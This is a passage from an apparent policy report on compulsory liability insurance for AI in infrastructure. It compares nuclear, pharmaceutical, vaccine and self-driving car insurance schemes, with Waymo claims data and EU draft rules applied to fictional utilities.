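In March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The insurers had $140 million of cover available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. The insurers later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had reached about $71 million.

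Insurers could easily afford this. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns* (Davidson and Thornton, 1985) found no significant loss to shareholders in a sample of ANI's member companies. The accident was too small to test the second layer, but it showed that the scheme could pay people quickly.

The plant's owner lost far more than its neighbours did. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) gives an estimate of $1 billion for the cleanup, and the owner also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity. The NRC responded by requiring owners to insure their own sites as well. The minimum cover is now $1.06 billion.

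A nuclear operator has a strong reason to avoid accidents even if it never has to compensate its neighbours, because its own property is at risk. AI operators often have less of their own property at risk. Fenland's fire burned other people's buildings, while the company lost little more than a power line.

### How insurers inspect the plants

ANI employs nuclear engineers who regularly visit the plants it covers. Dubin and Rothwell describe how the engineers' findings affected the premium in the 1980s. ANI started with the size of the reactor, the number of people nearby and the value of nearby property. Once a reactor had run for two years, ANI also gave it an Engineering Rating Factor, based on radiation exposure, regulatory record, significant incidents and the condition of the containment, the structure that keeps radiation in.

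A good rating could cut the premium by up to 20%, and a bad one could raise it by up to 30%. The best-rated plant would therefore pay almost 40% less than an otherwise identical plant with the worst rating.

The difference is small in dollars. If the same range applied to today's $1.1 million premium, the best plant would pay $550,000 a year less than the worst. By comparison, Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the first utilities to install the control-room safety systems required after Three Mile Island would spend $17 million. They also note that utilities can usually pass their premiums on to customers. Calder's sensors would lose much of their appeal if its regulator let it add the whole premium to water bills, because its customers would get the savings.

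It is also hard to tell how much ANI's ratings add to what the regulator already knows. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with NRC reports and with a safety index kept by the industry's own inspectors. Some correlation with the NRC reports is to be expected, because ANI rated plants partly on their regulatory record. The correlation with the industry's index is better evidence, because that index is usually private.

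ANI's monopoly probably makes its inspections stricter, because nuclear operators cannot buy this cover elsewhere, whereas customers in the cyber market could switch to an insurer that asked fewer questions. ANI can also give a plant detailed safety advice without worrying that a rival will then offer the safer plant a lower premium.

Trout points out that having a monopoly insurer has a drawback when victims must prove carelessness. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by making sure every company meets the usual standard, and has less reason to raise that standard. This would matter for most AI operators, including Fenland.

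Inspectors also concentrate on the harms most likely to produce claims. By 1980, ANI was worried about lawsuits over routine radiation exposure at work, and its engineers inspected plants partly to prevent such lawsuits, according to *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980).

For new reactors, the insurer's engineers get involved before the plant is built. Willis Towers Watson's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with one of ANI's engineering directors, presents the insurer's review as one of the factors that decide whether a project goes ahead. Willis Towers Watson is an insurance broker, so it has a reason to stress this, but a developer cannot run its reactor without compulsory insurance.

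### The mutual and the industry's own inspectors

Nuclear utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers their own losses rather than harm to their neighbours. It pays for damage to a plant and, after a waiting period, for replacement electricity while the plant is shut.

NEIL's members have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Trout describes a case in which a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, and INPO went to the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

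NEIL is currently the only company that sells the on-site insurance the NRC requires, so in practice the requirement also makes every plant owner accept inspections by the industry's private inspectors.

Utilities have reason to want those inspections to be strict, because an accident at one plant could cost every other owner $158 million per reactor, deplete an insurer they own together and turn the public against nuclear power. Retrospective premiums may therefore improve safety more by leading companies to press each other to operate safely than by affecting any one company's budget. But NEIL's link to INPO grew out of insurance for the utilities' own property, so a law that only required AI operators to carry liability insurance would not necessarily produce a similar link.

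### The claim that insurers judged the risk better

Trout argues that nuclear insurers understood the danger better than the government did. Trout reports that insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor runs, while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put it at one in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 NRC study of actual incidents as evidence that the insurers' estimate was closer.

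Trout's 2025 paper traces the figure of one in 400 to a 1981 report by Chernick and colleagues, who inferred it from insurers' premiums.

Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, made a similar calculation in 1973 at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Insurers were charging $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover above the first $40 million. Denenberg assumed that 42% went on expenses, which left $580 a year to pay claims. At that rate, an insurer would break even if a $1 million loss happened about once in 1,700 years.

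In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, Wood applied the method in 1981 to an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, for which insurers had by then settled claims for $25 million. The premiums implied odds of about one in 1,060 per reactor-year, and the government study implied odds of one in 33,000. American reactors had had one such accident in about 500 reactor-years, which is about twice the rate the premiums implied and about 66 times the rate the study implied.

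The answer varies a lot with the method and the kind of accident:

| Estimate | Based on | Kind of accident | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denenberg, 1973 | Premiums | $40 million to $95 million of harm off the site | 1 in 1,700 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Engineering model | Melted core | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chernick and colleagues, 1981 | Premiums | Damaged core | 1 in 400 |
| Wood, 1981 | Premiums | Claims the size of Three Mile Island's | 1 in 1,060 |
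| Dubin and Rothwell, 1987 | Premiums | Large release of radiation with serious harm | About 1 in 110 |

A premium is a poor guide to how likely an insurer thinks a loss is. Wood stresses that insurers may never have believed the odds were one in 1,700, because the price could include extra profit or a reward for taking on an unusual risk. The head of the nuclear insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. Denenberg's result may therefore reflect the insurers' minimum price more than their view of reactor risk.

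Dubin and Rothwell report that ANI refunded 37% of its 1973 premiums ten years later, under a plan that tied refunds to the industry's losses. Insurers were growing more relaxed before Three Mile Island. Deitchman and King, who both worked for an insurance broker, wrote in *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* (1976) that the industry's safety record had justified the insurers' confidence and brought much lower rates.

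The government had seen pessimistic figures too. In the 1960s its contractor, Planning Research Corporation, could say only that a reactor's chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this estimate and a second one, under which accidents were almost impossible.

Three Mile Island is strong evidence against the official study's estimate of one accident in 33,000 reactor-years, which implies only a 1.5% chance of such an accident in the first 500 reactor-years. We can't tell from the accident which of the higher estimates was right, because the chance would have been about 38% at one in 1,060 and about 71% at one in 400.

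Insurers with money at stake priced a new technology cautiously and avoided the overconfidence of the government's engineers. This is useful evidence for AI insurance. But the figures are averages for all reactors, so they do not show that insurers could tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. Calder's discount for installing sensors depends on an insurer being able to tell the difference.

### The cap as a subsidy

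Critics see the cap on liability as a hidden subsidy, because plant owners do not pay for harm above it. *Regulation* (2002), a magazine of the free-market Cato Institute, lists Price-Anderson among nuclear power's implicit subsidies. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, called the scheme, which could then pay about $660 million, badly underfunded for a serious accident. It can now pay more than $16 billion, but a disaster in a densely populated area could still cost more.

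Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. Suppose a utility with one reactor and $10 billion of assets causes $12 billion of harm. If the utility had only a $500 million policy and there were no Price-Anderson Act, the victims could collect at most $10.5 billion, and the utility would go bankrupt. Under the Act, they would collect the full $12 billion, and the utility's share would be about $121 million.

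The Act would leave these victims better off, but it would also cut the utility's loss in damages from $10 billion to $121 million. The utility would still lose its reactor, which may be enough to keep it careful. An AI operator with little property of its own at risk would not have that second reason to be careful.

Dubin and Rothwell proposed charging safer plants less after an accident, but Congress has kept the shares equal. In their model, an average utility facing a $65 million assessment waited 3.58 years before installing a new safety system. If installing it cut the utility's assessment by 30%, the wait fell to 1.65 years. At the $5 million assessment then in force, the same discount shortened the wait by only about two months. These results come from assumed costs and accident rates rather than observations of utilities, but the reasoning applies to any shared fund.

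### Who made the plants safer

Trout says that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers much of the credit. The insurers' effect is hard to separate from other influences. The NRC can shut a plant, INPO inspects it, and its staff have learned from decades of experience. Much of this changed after Three Mile Island, and there are no uninsured American plants for comparison.

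*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes nuclear insurance as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies. That seems fairer than crediting any one of them. The government's part may soon change, because the NRC (2026) has proposed extensive changes to its rules on licensing and safety oversight. If public inspections became lighter while ANI's stayed the same, the effect of the insurer's inspections might become easier to see.

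### What could carry over to AI operators

The nuclear scheme would be easiest to copy in an industry with a few large operators that a regulator already knows, such as electricity transmission. Grid companies could form a pool or a mutual, hire engineers who understand their control systems, and make membership of a shared inspectorate a condition of cover. Neighbouring grid monopolies rarely compete for customers, so they would lose little by telling each other about failures.

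A legislator could also copy how the Act sets the required amount. American Nuclear Insurers explains that operators must buy the most cover that private insurers will sell, and the requirement rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. An AI rule written this way would never require more cover than insurers offer. But the required amount would start at about $50 million, which is too little to change Calder's decision about its sensors.

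Retrospective premiums would be riskier for AI. They work for nuclear power because if one reactor melts down, the operators of 94 others can still pay. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments. A faulty update from one of them could cause accidents at dozens of utilities on the same day, and each would owe money for the others' accidents while facing claims of its own. Shared payments make more sense for mistakes specific to one operator, such as connecting the AI to a broken sensor. A layered scheme for AI would have to treat these two kinds of loss differently.

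Channelling all liability to the operator would also be a mistake for many AI systems. Fenland cannot repair a fault in a model it did not build, and the law would protect the developer, the only company that could. Trout would channel liability for AI catastrophes to the developer instead. Another option is to make the operator pay victims first, then let it recover money from a developer at fault. This would keep the claims process simple without protecting the developer from liability. The developer's liability cap in Fenland's contract would defeat this rule unless the law overrode it.

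Inspections would be the hardest part of the nuclear system to reproduce for AI. ANI's engineers visit about a hundred reactors that rarely move, change slowly and cannot operate without a licence. Thousands of companies use AI, and CSIS finds that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. An engineer who inspected a hospital's AI once a year might find that the developer had replaced the model several times since the last visit.

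## How medicines and self-driving vehicles are insured

American Nuclear Insurers can send an engineer to every plant it covers, but nobody can inspect every use of a medicine or every car journey. Insurers of medicines and self-driving cars therefore depend more on liability rules, official approval and statistics. Medicines are a useful guide to insuring harm that takes years to appear. Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems with enough insurance claims to compare with those of human drivers.

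### Germany's law after thalidomide

Between 1957 and 1961 the West German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative. Women who took it while pregnant gave birth to about 5,000 children with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. West Germany did not then require companies to prove that a new medicine was safe, so the parents would have struggled to show that Grünenthal had been careless by the standards of the time. In 1970 the company agreed to pay 100 million Deutschmarks, which the government later put into a foundation along with money of its own. Grünenthal's contribution ran out in 1997, and the federal government has paid the survivors' monthly pensions ever since.

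Parliament responded in 1976 with a new *Medicinal Products Act*, which made drug companies strictly liable. A company has to pay if its medicine, used as intended, kills or significantly injures someone and the harm is worse than medical knowledge can justify. It would have to pay for a sedative that deforms children, but not for a cancer drug that makes patients' hair fall out. The company is also liable if a misleading label or leaflet led to the injury.

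The company that markets the medicine under its own name carries the liability. According to the law firm Luther, a contract manufacturer that makes the medicine to that company's specifications does not. The hospital that hands out the tablets is not liable either. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to insure, whereas nuclear law requires the operator to.

*Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*, an English text of this part of the Act, sets out the limits on what a company can owe under strict liability. The limit for each person is €600,000, or a pension of €36,000 a year. The combined limit for everyone injured by the same medicine is €120 million, or pensions totalling €7.2 million a year. These amounts date from 2002, when a bill in the Bundestag replaced limits of one million and 200 million Deutschmarks with slightly higher ones in euros. German consumer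 prices have risen by more than half since then.

The €120 million would pay the maximum to only 200 people. The Act scales down every award once the total passes the limit, so if another drug injured 5,000 people, they would get an average of €24,000. Victims could claim more by proving that the company was at fault, but then they would face the same problem as the thalidomide parents.

The company must have cover up to these limits. It can buy liability insurance or arrange a bank guarantee, and Faure and Li want a similar choice for AI. German insurers share the largest drug losses through a reinsurance pool, much as nuclear insurers share theirs.

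### Proving that a medicine caused the injury

Since 2002, German courts have had to presume that a medicine caused a patient's injury if the medicine could have caused it in that patient. To decide this, they consider the dose, how long the patient took the medicine, when the injury appeared and how healthy the patient was beforehand. The company can defeat the presumption by identifying something else that could have caused the injury in that patient, although it usually cannot name another medicine as that cause.

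This works well for injuries that are otherwise very rare, like those from thalidomide, but much less well for common illnesses. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that patients taking it had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 among patients taking a placebo. At those rates, if 150 Vioxx patients had such an event, about 78 would have had it anyway and about 72 had it because of the drug, but no doctor could tell which patients were in which group.

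Many courts ask whether the drug more likely than not caused the harm. For each of the 150 patients, the chance that it did is 48%, so on the statistics alone none of them would win. If a slightly more dangerous drug had raised the chance to 51%, all of them could have won. The German presumption does not solve this problem, because a company can point to a patient's smoking or high blood pressure as another possible cause. Patients' families would face the same problem if an AI system slightly raised the death rate in a hospital.

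Patients also need information that the company holds. German law lets them demand that the company disclose what it knows about a drug's side effects, including suspected cases. The extent of this right is still in dispute, and Fiedler (2026), in *Arzneimittelhaftung*, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered it in a case against a vaccine manufacturer. A similar right for AI would cover the system's logs and the developer's incident reports. Without it, the householders affected by Fenland's fire might never learn that the software had misread a sensor.

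An injured patient in Germany normally has three years to sue after learning about the injury and who was responsible for it, with a final deadline 30 years after the event that caused the injury. These time limits help people whose illness develops slowly, but an insurer may have to keep money aside for claims on a drug that the manufacturer stopped selling decades ago.

### Cover for clinical trials

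People who volunteer for a drug trial take a risk that nobody can yet measure well. A 2014 European Union regulation requires member states to ensure that injured volunteers can get compensation through insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement. Germany requires a policy that provides at least €500,000 for each volunteer who dies or becomes permanently unable to work. The policy pays even if nobody is legally liable, which makes it closer to accident insurance than to liability insurance.

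A London trial in 2006 showed why the amount of insurance matters. The British regulator had approved the trial, but six healthy men suffered organ failure after their first dose of an antibody called TGN1412. TeGenero, the small German company developing the drug, reportedly had £2 million of insurance and became insolvent within months, which left it judgment-proof, like Calder Water.

A legislator could require the same kind of cover while a utility pilots a new AI controller. Such a pilot also exposes the people who live near the utility's power lines to an experiment, and unlike the men in London, they did not volunteer for it.

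### The American vaccine fund

In 1976 American insurers refused to cover the manufacturers of a new swine flu vaccine, so the federal government took on the liability. The vaccine turned out to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over a childhood vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

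A tax on vaccines pays for the fund, at 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. People who think a covered vaccine injured them have to claim from the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. To claim, they do not need to prove that anyone was careless. The 1986 law capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, while medical costs have no fixed cap.

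The fund handles causation with a published table that lists the injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must appear. Under the version adopted in 2017, people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine did not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The government had to pay unless it could show another cause. People whose symptoms began later could still claim, but they had to prove that the vaccine was responsible.

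With a table, officials can weigh the statistics once, when they decide which injuries to list, and the people deciding individual claims don't have to weigh them again. But the fund ends up paying some people who would have fallen ill anyway, and it may turn away others whom a vaccine did injure.

The programme is less generous when an injury takes time to appear or be understood. Claimants must apply within three years of the first symptom, even if nobody suspected the vaccine at the time. If the government later adds an injury to the table, people who suffered it in the previous eight years get two more years to apply.

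A fund like this would be hard to set up for AI in infrastructure today, because nobody has the records needed to write the table. A flat tax also doesn't reward safer products. The manufacturer of a vaccine with few side effects pays the same 75 cents as the maker of one with many, so the regulator has to ensure safety.

### Who judges whether a medicine is safe

Drug insurers leave most of the safety assessment to the licensing authority. A company has to test a new medicine on people, often thousands of them, before selling it, and the authority's scientists examine the results. An insurer has no legal power to demand such trials, and the premium for one drug would rarely pay for them. Underwriters generally look at the type of drug, how much the company expects to sell and in which countries, and the history of claims. If a drug worries them, they can exclude it or charge more.

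The authority's trials can miss rare injuries. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 of every million patients would be injured. Authorities therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they license a drug, and insurers can use those reports.

Insurers of AI in infrastructure have much less safety evidence to rely on than insurers of medicines. Few countries, if any, make a utility put an AI controller through anything like a drug trial before connecting it to the grid, so the insurer would have to test the system or pay someone else to do it. Experience with medicines suggests that compulsory insurance can compensate people reasonably well even if insurers can't judge safety well themselves, but only because a public authority does so.

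### The British rule that the insurer pays first

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is meant to spare crash victims an argument over whether the driver or the software was to blame. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The victims can include the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who was liable to the victims, such as the manufacturer.

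The insurer can refuse to compensate policyholders who altered the software against the terms of the policy or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but can then reclaim the money from the policyholder.

If the same rule applied to Fenland, its insurer would have to pay the householders up to the limit of the policy, without waiting for a court to decide who caused the fire. The insurer would then take over the householders' claim against the developer, so the liability cap in Fenland's contract would not apply. The insurer would still have to prove that the developer was liable to the householders, which in Britain could mean proving negligence. An insurer with expert staff and many similar cases has a better chance of proving this than the eleven households do.

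In *Insuring AI*, Lior (2022) prefers Britain's approach of extending existing insurance to AI over creating a new scheme, because regulators and insurers lack the knowledge, resources and time to design new policies. Extending existing insurance is easier for cars than for infrastructure. Drivers already had to carry insurance, so Parliament only had to change what it covered, but many utilities have no compulsory liability policy to extend.

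The 2018 rule came into force in April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves. The government had listed none when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The 2024 Act keeps the pay-first rule and replaces the list with a system of authorisation. A company must satisfy the government that its car can drive itself safely and legally, and remains responsible for how the car drives afterwards. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. In June 2025 it said that commercial pilots of cars with no safety driver could begin in spring 2026 and that the whole Act would take effect in the second half of 2027.

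### How much cover a self-driving car needs

California requires a company that tests or deploys self-driving cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, either through insurance or, as German drug companies can, through an alternative such as a bond. An ordinary Californian motorist must carry only $60,000 of injury cover per accident, but a single serious injury can cost more than $5 million. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

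The $5 million requirement also applies to the company as a whole, however many cars it has. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says that Waymo raised $5 billion in October and wants five times as many cars by the end of 2027. A company with that much money can pay most claims with or without insurance. The requirement matters more for a small competitor, for which $5 million may be too little.

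Germany instead raised the amount that victims can claim. The keeper of a car is strictly liable for up to €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage per accident. Both limits double if an automated driving system caused the accident. Victims who can prove fault can claim more.

Waymo plans to start its European service in Germany. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, reports that the German insurer Allianz will work with the company on fleet insurance and product liability cover. Waymo both builds the driving system and runs the cars, so an insurer that covered both activities would have nobody else to recover money from if the software failed. The rules for recovering money from the developer matter much more when a utility buys its AI from another company.

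Those rules are also changing in Germany. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) describes a draft product liability law, scheduled to take effect on 9 December 2026, that responds to the growing use of software and AI in products.

### Waymo's insurance claims

The best-known comparison of AI and human insurance claims comes from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, whose staff wrote it together and published it in December 2024. It covers 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. For the human baseline, the researchers used Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles, adjusted to match the areas where Waymo drives. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the main results, and the expected claims follow from the same comparison:

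| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction compared with the newest human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 26 | 92% | 90% |

Waymo had two injury claims over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 26. Even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had seven, the reduction would still have been 73%. The last column of the table compares Waymo with newer cars, which have features such as automatic braking. Comparing it only with older cars would have overstated the benefit of its software, because some of the reduction would have come from newer equipment.

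Waymo supplied the data and helped to write the study, so independent evidence is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in the same four cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, the driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. That rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

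The results varied by city. In San Francisco the crash rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin it was 4% higher. The Austin result is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo kept off freeways during the study and that its cars often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are on board to be hurt.

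Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, whereas the Swiss Re study counted liability claims, which are closer to what an insurer pays for.

Fewer injury claims do not guarantee lower costs for insurers. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. A "nuclear verdict" is a very large jury award, and juries may be harsher on a wealthy technology company than on a driver who looked away for a second. Suppose human drivers produce 26 injury claims that cost $50,000 each, for a total of $1.3 million. A robotaxi fleet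 that produced two claims over the same distance would cost its insurer the same amount if juries awarded $650,000 for each.

American insurers are not yet ready to price the two kinds of driving differently. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade association, wants reliable data on the frequency, causes and severity of losses from automated cars, and on repair costs, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. IIHS notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo among these companies publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

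### What an insurer can learn from a fleet

An insurer setting a price for Phoenix has to decide how much to trust Waymo's record in Phoenix and how much to rely on its record elsewhere. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, use a method called credibility for this. The weight on the local record is

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is larger when local records are noisy and smaller when cities really do differ in risk. Jang applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. Many of these crashes were minor. K comes out at about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of its estimate.

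| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The estimate for Phoenix is 4.37, which is 0.455 times its own rate of 2.90 plus 0.545 times the four-city average of 5.59. Austin's own rate is the worst of the four, but Austin has so few miles that the method treats most of the difference from the average as chance.

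Predictions for a new city are much less reliable. Jang used a more detailed model, which compares cities by their roads, pedestrians and past crashes, to estimate the crash rate in Miami before Waymo had a usable record there. The model's 95% range runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, about a 250-fold difference. An insurer should also be wary of the model's middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver, because all three are well below the rate in any of the four cities where Waymo already had a record.

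New software causes a similar problem. Jang points out that each software release changes the risk all at once, unlike the slow changes in how a human population drives. An insurer therefore can't treat all of Waymo's miles as the record of a single driver.

### Why a grid controller is harder to judge

A large fleet soon drives enough miles to replace its old safety record with a new one. In the four cities above, Waymo drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it now drives as many miles as the Swiss Re study covered about every seven weeks. If a software update made its cars as dangerous as human drivers, the insurer would receive about 16 injury claims a month and would soon notice the change.

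Fenland has one controller. The insurer would need about 150 years of operation without a serious fire to be 95% sure that the controller has less than a 2% chance of starting one in any year. If 100 utilities ran the same controller in similar conditions, they would build up that record in 18 months, but only if the developer didn't change the software in that time. The insurer would also have to decide how far one utility's record applies to another, just as it does with Phoenix and Miami.

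The insurer also needs data on human performance to compare the controller with. Swiss Re had insurance records covering 200 billion miles of human driving. No comparable records exist for engineers switching power lines, so even a good safety record might not show that the controller was safer than the people it replaced.

Waymo's record is good evidence about ordinary injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, which can bring the largest claims. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's 271 million miles. Rare disasters are the main reason to insure a grid controller.

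The following table compares the German scheme for medicines with the British one for self-driving vehicles.

| | Medicines in Germany | Self-driving vehicles in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | The company that markets the medicine, which may use a bank guarantee instead | The vehicle's user or owner, as for any car |
| Liability rule | Strict liability, with a presumption that a drug capable of causing the injury did cause it | The insurer pays without proof of fault, then recovers from whoever was liable |
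| Limit | €600,000 per person and €120 million per medicine | None for injuries; £1.2 million per accident for property damage |
| Who judges safety | The licensing authority, using the company's trials | The government, which authorises the vehicle under the 2024 Act |
| Delayed harm | Up to 30 years to sue, but the presumption fails if the patient had another likely cause | Usually three years to sue, from the accident or from learning of the injury |

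## Deciding who must insure, against what and for how much

German and British legislators had to decide who must buy the insurance, how much it pays and what victims must prove. Anyone drafting a law for AI in infrastructure faces the same choices. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) includes a full draft regulation that would have required operators of "high-risk" AI to carry liability insurance. It never became law, but it is specific enough to test on an example.

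Lindal Energy is a fictional electricity distributor in an EU country, with 1 million customers. It bought an AI agent from a developer that had built it on another company's large language model. The agent carries out 50,000 switching orders a year to isolate faults, make lines safe for repair and restore power. It also ranks customers who are behind on their bills, and Lindal disconnects the highest-ranked first.

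### Which AI systems to include

The European Parliament wanted an annex listing every high-risk system and critical sector, but left the annex blank. The Commission would review the list at least every six months, and each change would take effect six months after the Commission adopted it. A new kind of agent could therefore run for about a year before its operator had to insure it. The Parliament suggested strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then listed such a system, the listing would apply from the first proven incident. This backdated liability would help victims only if the operator could pay, because no insurer would have charged a premium to cover it at the time.

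In its infrastructure category, the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for efficiency or automation do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

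Lindal's switching agent probably counts, because a wrong order could electrocute a repair worker. The debt ranking is harder to classify because its purpose is to collect money, but disconnecting someone who depends on a home ventilator could kill them. The Act has a separate high-risk category for credit assessment, which may or may not include ranking people by their arrears.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples, based on draft guidelines, of which AI systems are high-risk. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdown is high-risk. AI that warns the control room of a coming outage is not, because engineers decide what to do and the grid can run safely without it. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances from the high-risk category, although it accepts that a bad forecast can disrupt the supply.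 None of the examples is an agent that carries out switching itself.

These boundaries may suit a safety regulation, but they suit an insurance law less well. People lose as much in a blackout whether an engineer followed bad advice from an AI system or the system opened the switch itself.

American lists of critical infrastructure are much broader. A presidential directive of 2013 named 16 sectors, and a 2024 memorandum kept them.

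| Service | EU AI Act's infrastructure category | American list |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, gas and water | Included | Included |
| Road traffic | Included | Included |
| Railways, ports and airports | Not included, though other parts of the Act cover some of their AI | Included |
| Hospitals | Not included, though other parts of the Act cover some medical devices | Included |
| Banks, farms and hotels | Not included | Included |

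Federal agencies use the American list to organise security, so it does not classify companies by what their AI does. An insurance law based on the list alone would treat a hotel's AI booking assistant the same as an AI that controls a dam. Montana came closer to a usable test in 2025, when it required companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, though not insurance.

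A drafter could take the services from the American list and add a test of what the AI can do. The duty to insure would apply to any operator of a listed service whose AI can change the service or decide who receives it, if an accident could also cost more than the operator can pay. The insurance would have to cover all the operator's AI. Motor insurance similarly covers the whole car, so nobody has to decide which parts are dangerous.

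### Operator, developer or both

The Parliament would have required two kinds of operator to insure. Lindal is a "frontend operator" because it benefits from using the system and has some control over the risk. The agent's developer is a "backend operator" if it keeps updating and supporting the agent. If the developer also counts as a producer under product liability law, that law would apply to it instead.

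Victims could claim the full amount from either operator. The one that paid could then recover part of the money from the other, according to how much control each had over the risk. If Lindal paid €3 million and the developer had 60% of the control, Lindal could recover €1.8 million. If the developer was bankrupt, Lindal would bear the whole €3 million.

Faure and Li object that making every potentially liable company insure the same risk adds unnecessary cost. They would put the duty to insure on whoever controls the activity. Other companies would remain liable, and the insurer could pay claims first and recover money from them later, as in Britain's scheme for self-driving cars.

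There is still a case for making developers insure. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, distinguish three ways AI causes harm: it is not capable enough for the task, its goals conflict with the user's, or someone misuses it. Under American law, they expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability for the first two, although a user who should have known a system's limits may be liable too. On that view, Lindal would be insuring many failures that it did not cause and cannot fix.

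People living near Lindal's power lines know that Lindal runs them, but may never find out whose model its agent uses. The claims process is simpler for them if Lindal carries the insurance and its insurer pursues the developer, provided the law overrides any liability cap in the developer's contract. The European Parliament only asked the Commission to consider whether the EU needed a rule against such clauses. A small developer might also need its own insurance, because Lindal's insurer could not recover €1.8 million from a company with no money.

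### Fault or strict liability

Whether liability is strict or based on fault affects how often insurers pay. Under the draft, operators of listed systems are strictly liable, even if they took care or the AI acted autonomously.

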